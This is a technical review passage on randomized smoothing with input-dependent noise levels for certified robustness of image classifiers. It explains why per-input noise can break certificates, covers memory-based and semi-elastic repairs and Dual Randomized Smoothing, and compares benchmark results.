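Súkeník and colleagues published a similar counterexample in the plane. Their base classifier returns one label inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin and another label outside it. At a point 50 units from the origin, the ascent keeps raising $\sigma$, and with enough steps the computed radius exceeds 50, so the certified region includes the origin. But at the origin, an ascent that starts from $\sigma = 0.25$ lowers $\sigma$ and returns the disc's label, which contradicts the certificate. Súkeník and colleagues concede that the example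 is extreme, but they argue that in practice two nearby inputs with sufficiently different noise levels are enough to make a certificate fail. For inputs with as many dimensions as an image, the general proof fails even when the difference is small. Sun and colleagues prove that a certificate holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified region, but the ascent does not ensure this.

### A memory of certified regions

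In the version of the paper published in 2022, Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the standard certificate is not sound for their classifier, and add a memory to repair it. The system stores every input it has classified, along with the label it returned and the certified region, which is a ball around the input. For a new input it chooses $\sigma$ and computes a label and a region as before, then compares them with everything in the memory:

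- If the new region overlaps no stored region with a different label, the label and the radius stand.
- If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the system returns the stored label instead and shrinks the new region until it fits inside the stored one.
- If the new input lies outside such a region but the two regions overlap, the input keeps its label and the system shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

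The system then stores the result. Stored regions with different labels cannot overlap, so any later input that falls inside a stored region gets that region's label. The certificate therefore holds for the combined system of network, ascent and memory, but only for inputs that arrive after the region is stored.

On the line, suppose someone submits 0 first. The system returns A and reserves everything within 1.057 of 0. When 1 arrives, its own vote gives B, but it lies inside the reserved region, so the system returns A with a radius of 0.057. Now suppose 1 comes first. The system returns B and reserves everything within 0.278 of 1. When 0 arrives, it keeps the label A, but its radius shrinks from 1.057 to 0.722. Neither order produces a contradiction, but the system's answers depend on the order. For example, if 0.8 arrives third, it gets A in the first case and B in the second.

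### What the memory costs

Storage grows with every query. At one byte per pixel value, a million colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels take about 150 gigabytes. The time per query grows too, since the system compares each new input with the whole memory. A larger burden is that the system needs a region for every input it stores, so it must run a full certification even when the user only wants a label, which a static smoothed classifier can return with far less computation. Alfarra and colleagues include the certification in their estimate of the computation per prediction, unless the input falls inside a region already stored.

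The memory also has to be shared. If two servers classify nearby images at the same moment, each can reserve a region that contradicts the other's. Súkeník and colleagues raise this objection against a related method by Wang and colleagues (2021), which also builds its regions as inputs arrive. They give the example of phones that all run the same classifier. Without synchronisation, an image inside a region certified on one phone may get a different label on another. A restart that erases the memory causes the same problem, so a face-recognition camera at a secure entrance would have to keep its memory for its whole working life, or its earlier predictions would be open to attack.

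Because the system's answers depend on the order of inputs, an attacker can affect other users' results by submitting an input first. On the line, whoever submits 0 first makes the system answer A to a later user who submits 1. If B is the correct answer for 1, the later user gets a wrong label with a certificate. On images, the attacker needs an altered picture that the system mislabels with a computed radius large enough to reach the original. This can't happen with a static classifier, because a valid radius that reached the original would mean that the original had the same label. When $\sigma$ is chosen for each input, the computed radius may be false, and the memory then makes the system give the original the same wrong label. The attacker must also know roughly which image the other user will send, which is plausible for a fixed camera or a widely shared picture but not for most private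 photographs. An attacker could also submit inputs just outside the region of interest, which would shrink other users' radii without changing their labels.

Even without this trick, the guarantee is weaker than a static certificate, because the memory protects an altered image only if the original is already stored. In an ordinary attack, the system receives only the altered image and may never see the original. A static certificate for the original still covers this case, because it holds whether or not anyone has submitted the original. With the memory, if the altered image arrives first, the system labels it by its own vote, and the original later gets a region that excludes the altered image. An operator could remove the dependence on order by loading trusted images in advance and then freezing the memory. But few new photographs would fall inside the stored regions, and the system could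 not certify the rest.

### Gains from a memory that never intervened

Alfarra and colleagues tested the method on networks trained in three ways: the noise training of Cohen and colleagues; SmoothAdv, which trains on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier; and MACER, which includes the certified radius in the training objective. The table gives certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5.

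| Training | Dataset | Fixed σ | σ chosen when certifying | σ chosen in training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| SmoothAdv | CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| MACER | CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| SmoothAdv | ImageNet | 54.6% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

The abstract reports an improvement over the strongest baseline of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. In the table, the best result beats the best fixed-$\sigma$ result by 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. Each result is the best over several training noise levels, and the new method's is also the best over different numbers of ascent steps, which gives it an extra setting to tune. The improvement is still consistent across datasets and training methods. Choosing $\sigma$ for each training image is sound,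 since training ends before any test input arrives. The main comparisons don't include networks trained this way but tested with a fixed $\sigma$, which would be a useful test because the standard proof would apply.

In all these experiments, Alfarra and colleagues never found two inputs with different labels and overlapping regions, so the memory changed no label or radius and the figures are the same as without it. They offer three explanations: images with many pixels are far apart compared with the radii; when two images are close together, the classifier tends to give them the same label; and the noise levels are at most 1, which limits the radii to about 4.

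The first explanation also makes the observation weak evidence of security. The test images are unrelated photographs, and hardly any lie within a certified radius of one another. But a certificate is a claim about the inputs within that radius, and an attacker would deliberately construct one there. The experiments did not look for such inputs. They show that the memory rarely matters for honest users with a few thousand unrelated pictures.

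Súkeník and colleagues make the same point by proposing an absurd method. It uses a classifier with very little noise, keeps a memory, and assigns every CIFAR-10 image a radius of 4 or 5 without any calculation. They expect no regions to overlap among the 10,000 test images, so the method would pass the same check and beat every published result. Alfarra and colleagues had considered arbitrary radii and replied that large ones would reduce accuracy, because later inputs would fall inside earlier regions and take their labels. This is true of a system that handles many inputs or is under attack, but it rarely happens on a standard test set, so benchmark results don't show whether a radius was carefully computed or invented. Súkeník and colleagues suggest reporting the worst certified accuracy over all orders of the test set, which would be fairer but would still leave out the attacker's own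 inputs.

These counterexamples have only one or two dimensions, so they don't establish how often the certificates are false for real image networks. A network trained on noisy images may well behave more smoothly than they do, but a certificate is supposed to guarantee robustness without relying on that.

### Tuning the shape of the noise

*UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) adapts the shape of the noise as well as its level. For any continuous noise distribution, it searches numerically for the smallest change to the input that could overturn the label, and uses the size of that change as the radius. This avoids a new derivation for every kind of noise, but the method overstates the radius if its search misses the smallest change. Where exact formulas exist, the computed radii match them closely.

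Hong and colleagues draw the noise for each pixel value from a family with density proportional to $e^{-|z/\alpha|^\beta}$, where $\beta = 2$ gives Gaussian noise and $\beta = 1$ gives Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Their C-OPT method tunes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ once for the whole dataset, and uses the resulting distribution both to train the network and to certify every test input. Their I-OPT method trains the network with standard noise, then searches separately for each test input to find the distribution that gives the largest certified radius.

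Lyu and colleagues judge that adapting the noise during training (C-OPT) is sound but adapting it at test time (I-OPT) is not. C-OPT fixes the noise before the test input arrives, so the defence is static. I-OPT has the same problem as choosing $\sigma$ for each input, because the deployed system would tune a new distribution for the attacked input.

Most of the reported benefit comes from I-OPT, the disputed variant. In the C-OPT experiment on MNIST's handwritten digits, the best $\beta$ against L2 attacks was 2.25. It raised the area under the certified-accuracy curve from 2.198 with Gaussian noise to 2.208, a gain of less than half a percent, measured on 1,000 images. Against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, the best setting beat Laplace noise by about 3%. With I-OPT, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 rose from 38.6% to 48.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.8% to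 62.6% on ImageNet. The headline improvement of 38.78%, for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, is also from I-OPT.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) accepts that the original and attacked inputs must share one noise distribution, and calls memory-based certification part of the "price paid for soundness". It also argues that reliable certification inherently depends on the clean input. The certified radius does depend on it, even in static smoothing, because the system computes the radius from votes around the clean image. But the static classifier can label an attacked image without having seen the clean one. If the noise were tuned to the clean image, the system would need that image, or a record of its noise settings, to run the classifier that the certificate describes.

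## Letting the noise level vary smoothly with the input

A system that sets $\sigma(x)$ by a fixed rule needs no memory, and its answers do not depend on the order of inputs. Its certificate must allow for the difference between $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(x+e)$, which is possible if $\sigma$ changes slowly enough. Súkeník and colleagues worked out how slowly $\sigma$ must change, and on images the limit is so strict that the noise level can hardly adapt.

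### The worst case for two noise levels

Take an image $x_0$ with noise level $\sigma_0$ and an attacked version $x_1$ with noise level $\sigma_1$. As in the static proof, the base classifier $f$ gives label A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x_0$ and is otherwise unknown. The worst possible $f$ gives another label, B, to the remaining copies of $x_0$ and to as many copies of $x_1$ as it can. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it gives B to the points $z$ that are most typical of $x_1$'s noise compared with $x_0$'s, which are those where the following quantity exceeds some cutoff:

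$$\frac{\|z-x_0\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac{\|z-x_1\|^2}{2\sigma_1^2}.$$

If the noise levels are equal, the $\|z\|^2$ terms cancel and the boundary is flat, as in Cohen and colleagues' proof. If they differ, the boundary is a sphere. When $\sigma_1$ is smaller than $\sigma_0$, label B fills a ball whose centre lies beyond $x_1$ on the line from $x_0$. When $\sigma_1$ is larger, B fills everything outside a ball whose centre lies on the other side of $x_0$. When the noise levels are similar, the ball is very large and its centre is far away. For example, with $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_1 = 0.49$, the centre is about 25 times as far from $x_0$ as $x_1$ is.

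B's share at $x_1$ has no simple formula, but standard software can compute it from the non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared length of a Gaussian vector with a non-zero mean. The proof covers $x_1$ if this share is below one half. The share never falls as $x_1$ moves away from $x_0$, so if it exceeds one half at distance zero, the proof fails at every distance for that pair of noise levels.

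### Why a few per cent is too much

When the two points coincide, only the width of the noise differs. The noise on one pixel value gives almost no information about that width, but the thousands of pixel values in an image together give a precise estimate. In $N$ dimensions, the length of a noise vector is close to $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ and varies by only about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, however large $N$ is.

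On CIFAR-10, where $N$ is 3,072, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. With $\sigma = 0.475$, the length is about 26.3. If $p = 0.999$, the worst-case classifier labels every noisy copy within 26.6 of the image as B, which covers 0.1% of the copies at the higher noise level but 81% at the lower one. Reducing $\sigma$ by 5% can therefore overturn a 99.9% majority without any change to the image. In two dimensions, $\sigma$ would have to fall by 96% to do the same.

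Súkeník and colleagues derive a simple one-sided bound for $\sigma_1 < \sigma_0$. The proof cannot cover $x_1$ if

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} < \sqrt{1-2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{N}}}.$$

For CIFAR-10 with $p = 0.999$, $-\ln(0.001)$ is 6.91. Dividing by 3,072 and taking the square root gives 0.0474, so the bound is $\sqrt{1-0.0948}$, or about 0.951. The full theorem is slightly stricter, at 0.953. The table gives the smallest ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ that each result allows. The last column uses the highest $p$ that a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can establish.

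| Dataset | Dimensions | Simple bound, p = 0.999 | Full theorem, p = 0.9 | Full theorem, p = 0.999 | Full theorem, p = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.901 | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet (256 × 256) | 196,608 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

On ImageNet, no vote of 100,000 copies can support a certificate if the noise falls by more than 0.7% anywhere inside the certified region. These thresholds are lenient. For CIFAR-10 with $p = 0.999$, computing the chi-squared probabilities directly gives a minimum ratio of 0.961, and a maximum of 1.040 when the noise increases. Both figures apply at distance zero, and the permitted range narrows as the distance grows. Proofs based on Rényi divergence have the same limit, because the divergence between two Gaussians of different widths grows with the dimension even when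 their centres coincide.

Methods that search for the best $\sigma$ separately for each image don't control how fast $\sigma$ changes with the input. Súkeník and colleagues doubt that the gradient ascent of Alfarra and colleagues would keep $\sigma$ within 4% throughout a certified region. They make a similar objection to Insta-RS, a 2021 method that changes $\sigma^2$ in steps. In one permitted setting, the smallest step changes $\sigma$ by about 3%, which rules out any ImageNet certificate that spans it. A randomised search might also choose noticeably different noise levels for the same image in two runs.

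### A limit on how fast the noise may change

To obtain valid radii, Súkeník and colleagues require $\sigma(x)$ to be semi-elastic with a constant $r$, which means that for all pairs of points

$$|\ln\sigma(x_0)-\ln\sigma(x_1)| \le r\,\|x_0-x_1\|_2.$$

With $r = 0.01$, the noise level can change by about 1% for each unit of L2 distance, so at distance $R$ from $x_0$ it must lie between $\sigma_0e^{-rR}$ and $\sigma_0e^{rR}$. Súkeník and colleagues prove that if the certificate holds at these two extremes, it also holds for every level in between. Certification then takes the usual 100,000 votes and searches for the largest $R$ at which B's worst-case share stays below one half at both extremes.

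When the noise levels differ by only a few per cent, a normal approximation gives a formula that shows what this costs:

$$R \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_0^2+2Nr^2}}.$$

If $r = 0$, this is the standard radius $\sigma_0\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The added term $2Nr^2$ reflects how easily a change in noise width can be detected from $N$ pixel values. For CIFAR-10 with $r = 0.01$, the radius shrinks by less than 1% at $\sigma_0 = 0.12$, by 2% at 0.25 and by 7% at 0.5. For ImageNet with $\sigma_0 = 0.5$, the same $r$ would shrink it by about 70%. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for any $\sigma(x)$, the radius never exceeds the standard one for the same $\sigma_0$ and $p$, so adapting the noise can help only by giving an image a better $\sigma_0$.

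A semi-elastic $\sigma$ can still differ widely between distant images, but images are not far enough apart for this to help much. In Alfarra and colleagues' example, $\sigma$ rose from 0.25 to 0.423 for one image. With $r = 0.01$, two images whose noise levels differ by that much must be at least 52.6 apart, and the largest possible distance on CIFAR-10, between an all-black image and an all-white one, is 55.4. The restriction tightens at higher resolution. Distances between images grow in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, but the noise has to grow at the same rate to keep the radii useful, and $r$ then has to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. The permitted relative difference in $\sigma$ between two typical images therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

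### Noise set by the nearest training images

Súkeník and colleagues tested the rule

$$\sigma(x) = \sigma_b\exp\!\big(r\,(d_k(x)-m)\big),$$

where $\sigma_b$ is a base noise level, $d_k(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest training images, and $m$ is a constant that sets the scale. They used $k = 20$. The idea is that isolated images tend to lie far from the decision boundary and crowded regions close to it. Moving $x$ by one unit changes its distance to any training image by at most one unit, so $d_k$ also changes by at most one unit and the rule is semi-elastic with constant $r$. The rule uses the raw test image, which usually breaks a certificate, but its sensitivity has a proven bound that the radius takes into account.

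Varying the noise level smoothly with the input was meant to ease three problems of static smoothing: the abrupt end of the certified-accuracy curve, the loss of accuracy at high noise, and unequal accuracy between classes. Heavy noise shrinks decision regions that other classes surround. In earlier work on CIFAR-10, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at $\sigma = 0.12$ to 22% at $\sigma = 1$, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at $\sigma = 1$.

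On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the rule certified more images at large radii than a static $\sigma = \sigma_b$ when $\sigma_b$ was 0.12 or 0.25, and generally did worse at 0.5. But it used more noise on average, about 5% more on CIFAR-10 with $r = 0.01$. The approximate formula explains the pattern on CIFAR-10. At $\sigma_b = 0.12$, the extra noise increases the radius by about 5% and the semi-elastic bound reduces it by less than 1%, but at 0.5 the reduction is larger than the increase.

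To separate the effect of adapting from that of adding noise, Súkeník and colleagues ran static classifiers at the rule's average noise level. The rule did not beat them on certified accuracy at any of the three levels, on either dataset. Accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, averaged over eight training runs, was almost identical as well:

| Base noise level | Static, at the base level | Static, at the rule's average | Varying, r = 0.01 |
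|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 85.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% |
| 0.25 | 79.2% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 0.50 | 67.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Accuracy was hardly more even across classes either. At $\sigma_b = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the class accuracies was 12.0 percentage points with the rule and 12.3 with the matched static noise. The remaining benefit is that the certified-accuracy curve ends less abruptly, because images that get more noise than average have a higher maximum radius.

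The rule did better on artificial data that suited it, where one class fills a narrow cone and the points are densest near its tip. In two dimensions with $r = 0.2$, the varying noise raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0% and enlarged the radii. In 400 dimensions, $r$ had to fall to 0.005, and accuracy was 62.3% with either kind of noise. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that the rule suits photographs less well because pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look. They leave better designs of $\sigma(x)$ to future work.

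The method adds little time. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 15 to 20 seconds, compared with 15 for static smoothing. The method could not certify ImageNet images because the chi-squared calculation becomes numerically unstable in so many dimensions. The instability also appears on small images when $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are almost equal. In that case, the code assumes a slightly larger gap than the true one, which is safe but shrinks the radius a little.

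### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to any proof that uses only the noise levels and the label's share of the votes, because $f$ could then be the ball-shaped classifier. It does not show that real networks have attacks inside the disputed radii, and an ordinary image classifier seems unlikely to change its answer because the noise was 4% weaker. A proof that used more information about $f$ might allow $\sigma$ to change faster. For static noise, some certificates already gain from estimating the smoothed classifier's gradient as well as its votes.

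The limit also applies only to changes of $\sigma$ inside the certified region. It does not affect the certificate of Sun and colleagues, which requires $\sigma$ to be constant inside that region but allows any variation outside it.

### Learning the noise level with a network

*Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks* (Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson) replaces the nearest-neighbour rule with a small neural network that outputs $\sigma(x)$. The proof extends a known property of static smoothing, described in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Let $g_c(x)$ be the average score that the base classifier gives to class $c$ on noisy copies of $x$. With a fixed $\sigma$, $\Phi^{-1}(g_c(x))$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. This gives the standard radius, because an attacker must move the input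 at least that far before another class can overtake the leading one.

For a varying $\sigma$, Bergstrom and colleagues prove the same kind of bound with the larger constant

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\big(1+2\,\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)\,K\big),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the lowest noise level that the network can output and $\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)$ is a limit on how much $\sigma$ changes per unit of distance. $K$ depends on the dimension $N$ and on $p_{\min}$, a small floor that keeps every class's score away from 0 and 1. The certified radius is half the gap between $\Phi^{-1}$ of the top two scores, divided by $L$. All the conditions are easy to enforce: the last layer adds $\sigma_{\min}$ to a non-negative output, weight normalisation limits $\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)$, and rescaling the base classifier's outputs keeps the scores above the floor. The proof also needs a certain ratio to decrease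 steadily between the two extreme scores, which Bergstrom and colleagues checked on a graph for MNIST's 784 dimensions.

The high-dimensional limit reappears because $K$ grows with the dimension $N$ and is at least about $\sqrt{N/2}$. Bergstrom and colleagues leave this growth to future work. On MNIST, with their floor of $10^{-7}$, $K$ is about 21, so a Lipschitz constant of only 0.023 doubles the bracket and halves every radius compared with static noise at $\sigma_{\min}$.

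They tested the method on MNIST with $\sigma_{\min} = 0.65$, training the noise network to maximise the average certified radius. They report that it matches the accuracy of static smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ or 0.5 at small radii and the robustness of $\sigma = 1$ at large ones, with almost no extra computation. But they also report constraining $\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)$ to 0.5, which makes $L$ about 34 and limits every radius to roughly 0.15, while the axis of their plot runs to 3. To certify a radius of 2, $\mathrm{Lip}(\sigma)$ would have to be below about 0.016. The trained network may have been much flatter than its constraint required, in which case the noise level was nearly constant within each certified region. Comparing it with a static classifier at $\sigma = 0.65$ would have shown how much the adaptation contributed, but they compared it only with 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A sound certificate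 also needs a confidence bound for the scores, which they estimated from 1,000 noisy copies per image, but the paper doesn't describe one.

### Shifting the input instead

Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, change the mean of the noise rather than its width. They show that zero-mean noise, even if it varies with the input, cannot move the decision boundary of a linear classifier, because the random changes to the score cancel on average. Their method instead pushes each input towards its probable class, estimated from the nearest training point. The average score of a linear classifier depends only on the mean of the noise, so the method needs no sampling.

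Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the base classifier returns "positive" above 0 and "negative" below. The nearest training points are at 1 (positive) and −3 (negative), and the method shifts inputs by 0.5. For an input at 0.2, the nearest training point is positive, so the method adds 0.5. This in effect moves the boundary from 0 to −0.5 and raises the radius from 0.2 to 0.7. The shift changes direction at −1, where the two training points are equally near, which is 1.2 from the input. The certified radius is the smaller of 0.7 and 1.2, so the shift is the same throughout the certified region.

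Anderson and Sojoudi report notable increases in accuracy and certified radii over conventional smoothing on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. For nonlinear networks, *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) gives the corresponding formula, which adds or subtracts a multiple of the size of the score's gradient at the input. The main restriction is that the method was designed for two classes, which limits its practical use, as *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) notes. The method must also store the training points it uses, and an input midway between training points of different classes gets a radius close to zero.

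## Certifying the choice of noise level before using it

The limit on how fast the noise level may change has no effect if the level is constant throughout the certified region. Sun and colleagues base Dual Randomized Smoothing on this fact. Their system first certifies its choice of noise level, by proving that no small change to the image would alter the choice, and then certifies the label at that level. The certificate is sound, and noise levels can differ by a factor of four between images. In their tests, though, a well-chosen single noise level certifies more images at small and medium radii.

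### Why local constancy is enough

Let $g(x,\sigma)$ be the label that a smoothed classifier returns at $x$ with noise level $\sigma$. Suppose that $\sigma(x)$ has the same value everywhere within a distance $R_\sigma$ of the input $x_0$, and that the static classifier with this value has the ordinary certified radius $R_c$ at $x_0$. The theorem states that the deployed system returns the same label for every input closer to $x_0$ than the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$. For any such input $x$,

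$$g(x,\sigma(x)) = g(x,\sigma(x_0)) = g(x_0,\sigma(x_0)).$$

The first equality holds because the noise level is the same at $x$ and $x_0$, and the second is the static certificate. Sun and colleagues formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Sun and colleagues' method avoids the high-dimensional limit because its proof never compares two noise levels. The noise level can even halve from one region to the next, because no certified region crosses the boundary between them. Sun and colleagues attribute avoiding the limit to basing their proof on the Lipschitz property of smoothed classifiers instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the two equalities work with any valid static certificate, including Cohen and colleagues' original one.

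For the base classifier on a line that returns B between 0.7 and 1.3 and A elsewhere, the computed radius of 1.057 at the input 0 was false when $\sigma$ was 1 at 0 and 0.1 at the input 1. Suppose a fixed rule instead assigns $\sigma = 1$ to inputs below 0.6 and $\sigma = 0.1$ to inputs from 0.6 to 1.4. At 0, $R_\sigma$ is 0.6, so the certified radius falls to 0.6 and no longer reaches 1. At 1, $R_\sigma$ is 0.4, so the radius stays at 0.278. Both certificates are now true, and the system needs no memory of earlier inputs. The drawback is that inputs near the boundary get small radii, however large their label's lead. An input at 0.59, for example, gets a radius of at most 0.01.

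### Two votes and two radii

To prove that $\sigma(x)$ is locally constant, Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier whose classes are noise levels. They call it the variance estimator. On CIFAR-10 it chooses between 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certification takes three steps:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the image with a fixed noise level $\sigma_e$, denoise each with a diffusion model and run the estimator on it. The most frequent answer is the chosen level $\sigma_c$, and the standard formula gives $R_\sigma$.
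2. Make 10,000 copies with noise level $\sigma_c$, denoise and classify them, and compute the label and $R_c$ in the usual way.
3. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

Either certificate can fail, and the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, even if the failures are related. Sun and colleagues allow each certificate a failure probability of 0.0005, which keeps the total to at most the usual 0.001. The stricter bounds reduce the radius only slightly. In one of their examples, with $\sigma = 1$, 100,000 copies and 99% of the votes for one label, it falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

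The estimator's noise level has to be at least as high as the highest level on the list. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2 times the noise level, so an estimator with $\sigma_e = 0.25$ would limit every final radius to about 0.8. Sun and colleagues therefore set $\sigma_e = 1.0$. This makes the estimator's task harder, because it must use heavily noised copies to identify the images that need light noise.

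### Training the estimator

For each training image, Sun and colleagues compute the certified radius at every noise level on the list, then train the estimator to predict which level gives the largest radius. They use only 100 noisy copies per level, since a rough radius is enough to rank the levels. The results changed little when they raised this number to 10,000, trained on only 20% of the images, or used a much smaller estimator network.

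Choosing the wrong noise level matters more for some images than for others. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, choosing either outer level loses the whole certificate. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a wrong choice reduces the radius by only 0.1. Sun and colleagues therefore train on soft targets in proportion to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the radius at each level. The middle level gets a target of 0.71 for the first image but only 0.36 for the second, so the training puts more weight on getting the first image right.

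The choice must also be stable, or $R_\sigma$ will be small. The training includes a consistency term, which penalises different answers on different noisy copies of the same image. With this term, the estimator picks the best noise level less often, but $R_\sigma$ limits the radius for fewer images. Overall, certified accuracy falls slightly at small radii and rises somewhat at larger ones.

Sun and colleagues then fine-tune the classifier on images with noise added at the levels the estimator chose. On CIFAR-10 they also retrain the estimator for the fine-tuned classifier, and the whole procedure takes about 19.5 hours on one graphics card. On ImageNet, computing the training targets alone took 42 hours on 128 cards.

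The theorem allows a different network for each noise level, because the system uses only one of them within $R_\sigma$. The estimator can therefore send each image to a network trained for the selected noise level, such as $\sigma = 0.25$ or $\sigma = 1.0$. Sun and colleagues tested networks trained for these two levels and found that replacing both with stronger ones improved the combined system without a new training method.

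Routing inside the base classifier needs no certificate of its own if the router works only on the randomly masked copies of the text, because the router and the parts it chooses between are then one fixed function and the standard proof applies. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, argue instead that ordinary smoothing does not cover mixture-of-experts language models, which run only some of their parts on each input, and they certify the routing.

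### Certified routing

The idea of certifying a choice first is older than Dual Randomized Smoothing. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines an accurate network that has no certificate with a smaller network that can be certified. A selector decides which network handles each image, and a certificate requires proofs for both the selector and the smaller network. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 2/255, the paper reports 90.1% accuracy on unattacked images and 27.5% certified accuracy. The proofs are deterministic, meaning they bound all of a network's possible outputs over a whole set of inputs, and such methods scale poorly to large networks.

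*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) replaced both proofs with randomized smoothing. Like the later Dual Randomized Smoothing, its system returns the smaller of two radii and gives each of the two tests half of the failure probability. The selector can simply send an image to the smoothed classifier if that classifier's probabilities are concentrated on few labels, and to the accurate network otherwise. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier alone was right on 57.2% of unattacked images and certified 42.2% at an L2 radius of 1.0. With the selector, the figures were 80.0% and 28.2%.

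Images that go to the accurate network get no certificate, so this design gives up robustness on some images to gain accuracy on them. Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies every option on its list, and the list can have more than two options.

### Multiscale smoothing

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, choose the noise level without a separate estimator. Their system first classifies the image at the highest noise level and returns a label if it wins more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority.

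If the system stops at level $\sigma_k$ with the label $\hat y$, two things could change the answer: $\hat y$ could lose its majority at $\sigma_k$, or another label could gain a majority at one of the higher levels. The certified radius is therefore

$$R = \min\Big\{\sigma_k\Phi^{-1}(p),\; \min_{k'>k,\; y\neq\hat y}\sigma_{k'}\Phi^{-1}(1-p_{k',y})\Big\},$$

where $p$ is a lower bound on the share of $\hat y$ at $\sigma_k$ and $p_{k',y}$ is an upper bound on the share of another label $y$ at the higher level $\sigma_{k'}$.

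Suppose that at $\sigma = 1.0$ "panda" gets 45% of the votes and "bear" 35%. Neither has a majority, so the system moves to $\sigma = 0.5$, where "panda" gets 90%. That share alone would give a radius of 0.64. But an input change of size 0.39 might raise "bear" to half of the votes at $\sigma = 1.0$, so the certified radius is 0.39. A smaller change might give "panda" a majority at $\sigma = 1.0$. The system would then stop there and still return "panda", so the noise level can change within the certified region. In Dual Randomized Smoothing it cannot, because the proof covers the noise level as well as the label.

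Multiscale smoothing stops at the highest noise level at which a label has a majority, which may not be the level that gives the largest radius. A label with 55% of the votes at $\sigma = 1.0$ gets a radius of at most 0.13. If the same label has 95% at $\sigma = 0.5$, that level would give a radius of 0.82, but the method has already stopped. Sun and colleagues criticise the method for overestimating the best noise level in this way.

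The search also stops when a wrong label wins a majority. With $\sigma = 1.0$ alone, Jeong and Shin's classifier had no confident majority on 43.8% of CIFAR-10 images and gave a confident wrong label on 7.6%. Searching three noise levels reduced the first figure to 5.0% but increased the second to 14.5%. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the denoiser to produce more varied images when the classifier would be wrong, which breaks up false majorities and lets the search continue. Requiring more votes also improves accuracy but reduces robustness. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% increased certified accuracy at radius 0 from 81.1% to 83.9% and lowered it at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

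### Results against Multiscale and single noise levels

All the systems in Sun and colleagues' comparison remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. Fine-tuning further trains the classifier in the dual system and the denoiser in Multiscale. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 |
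|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single level, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single level, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Single level, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

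The abstract highlights relative gains over Multiscale of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, which are gains of 6.1, 5.7 and 3.4 percentage points. At radius 0, Multiscale is 6 percentage points ahead.

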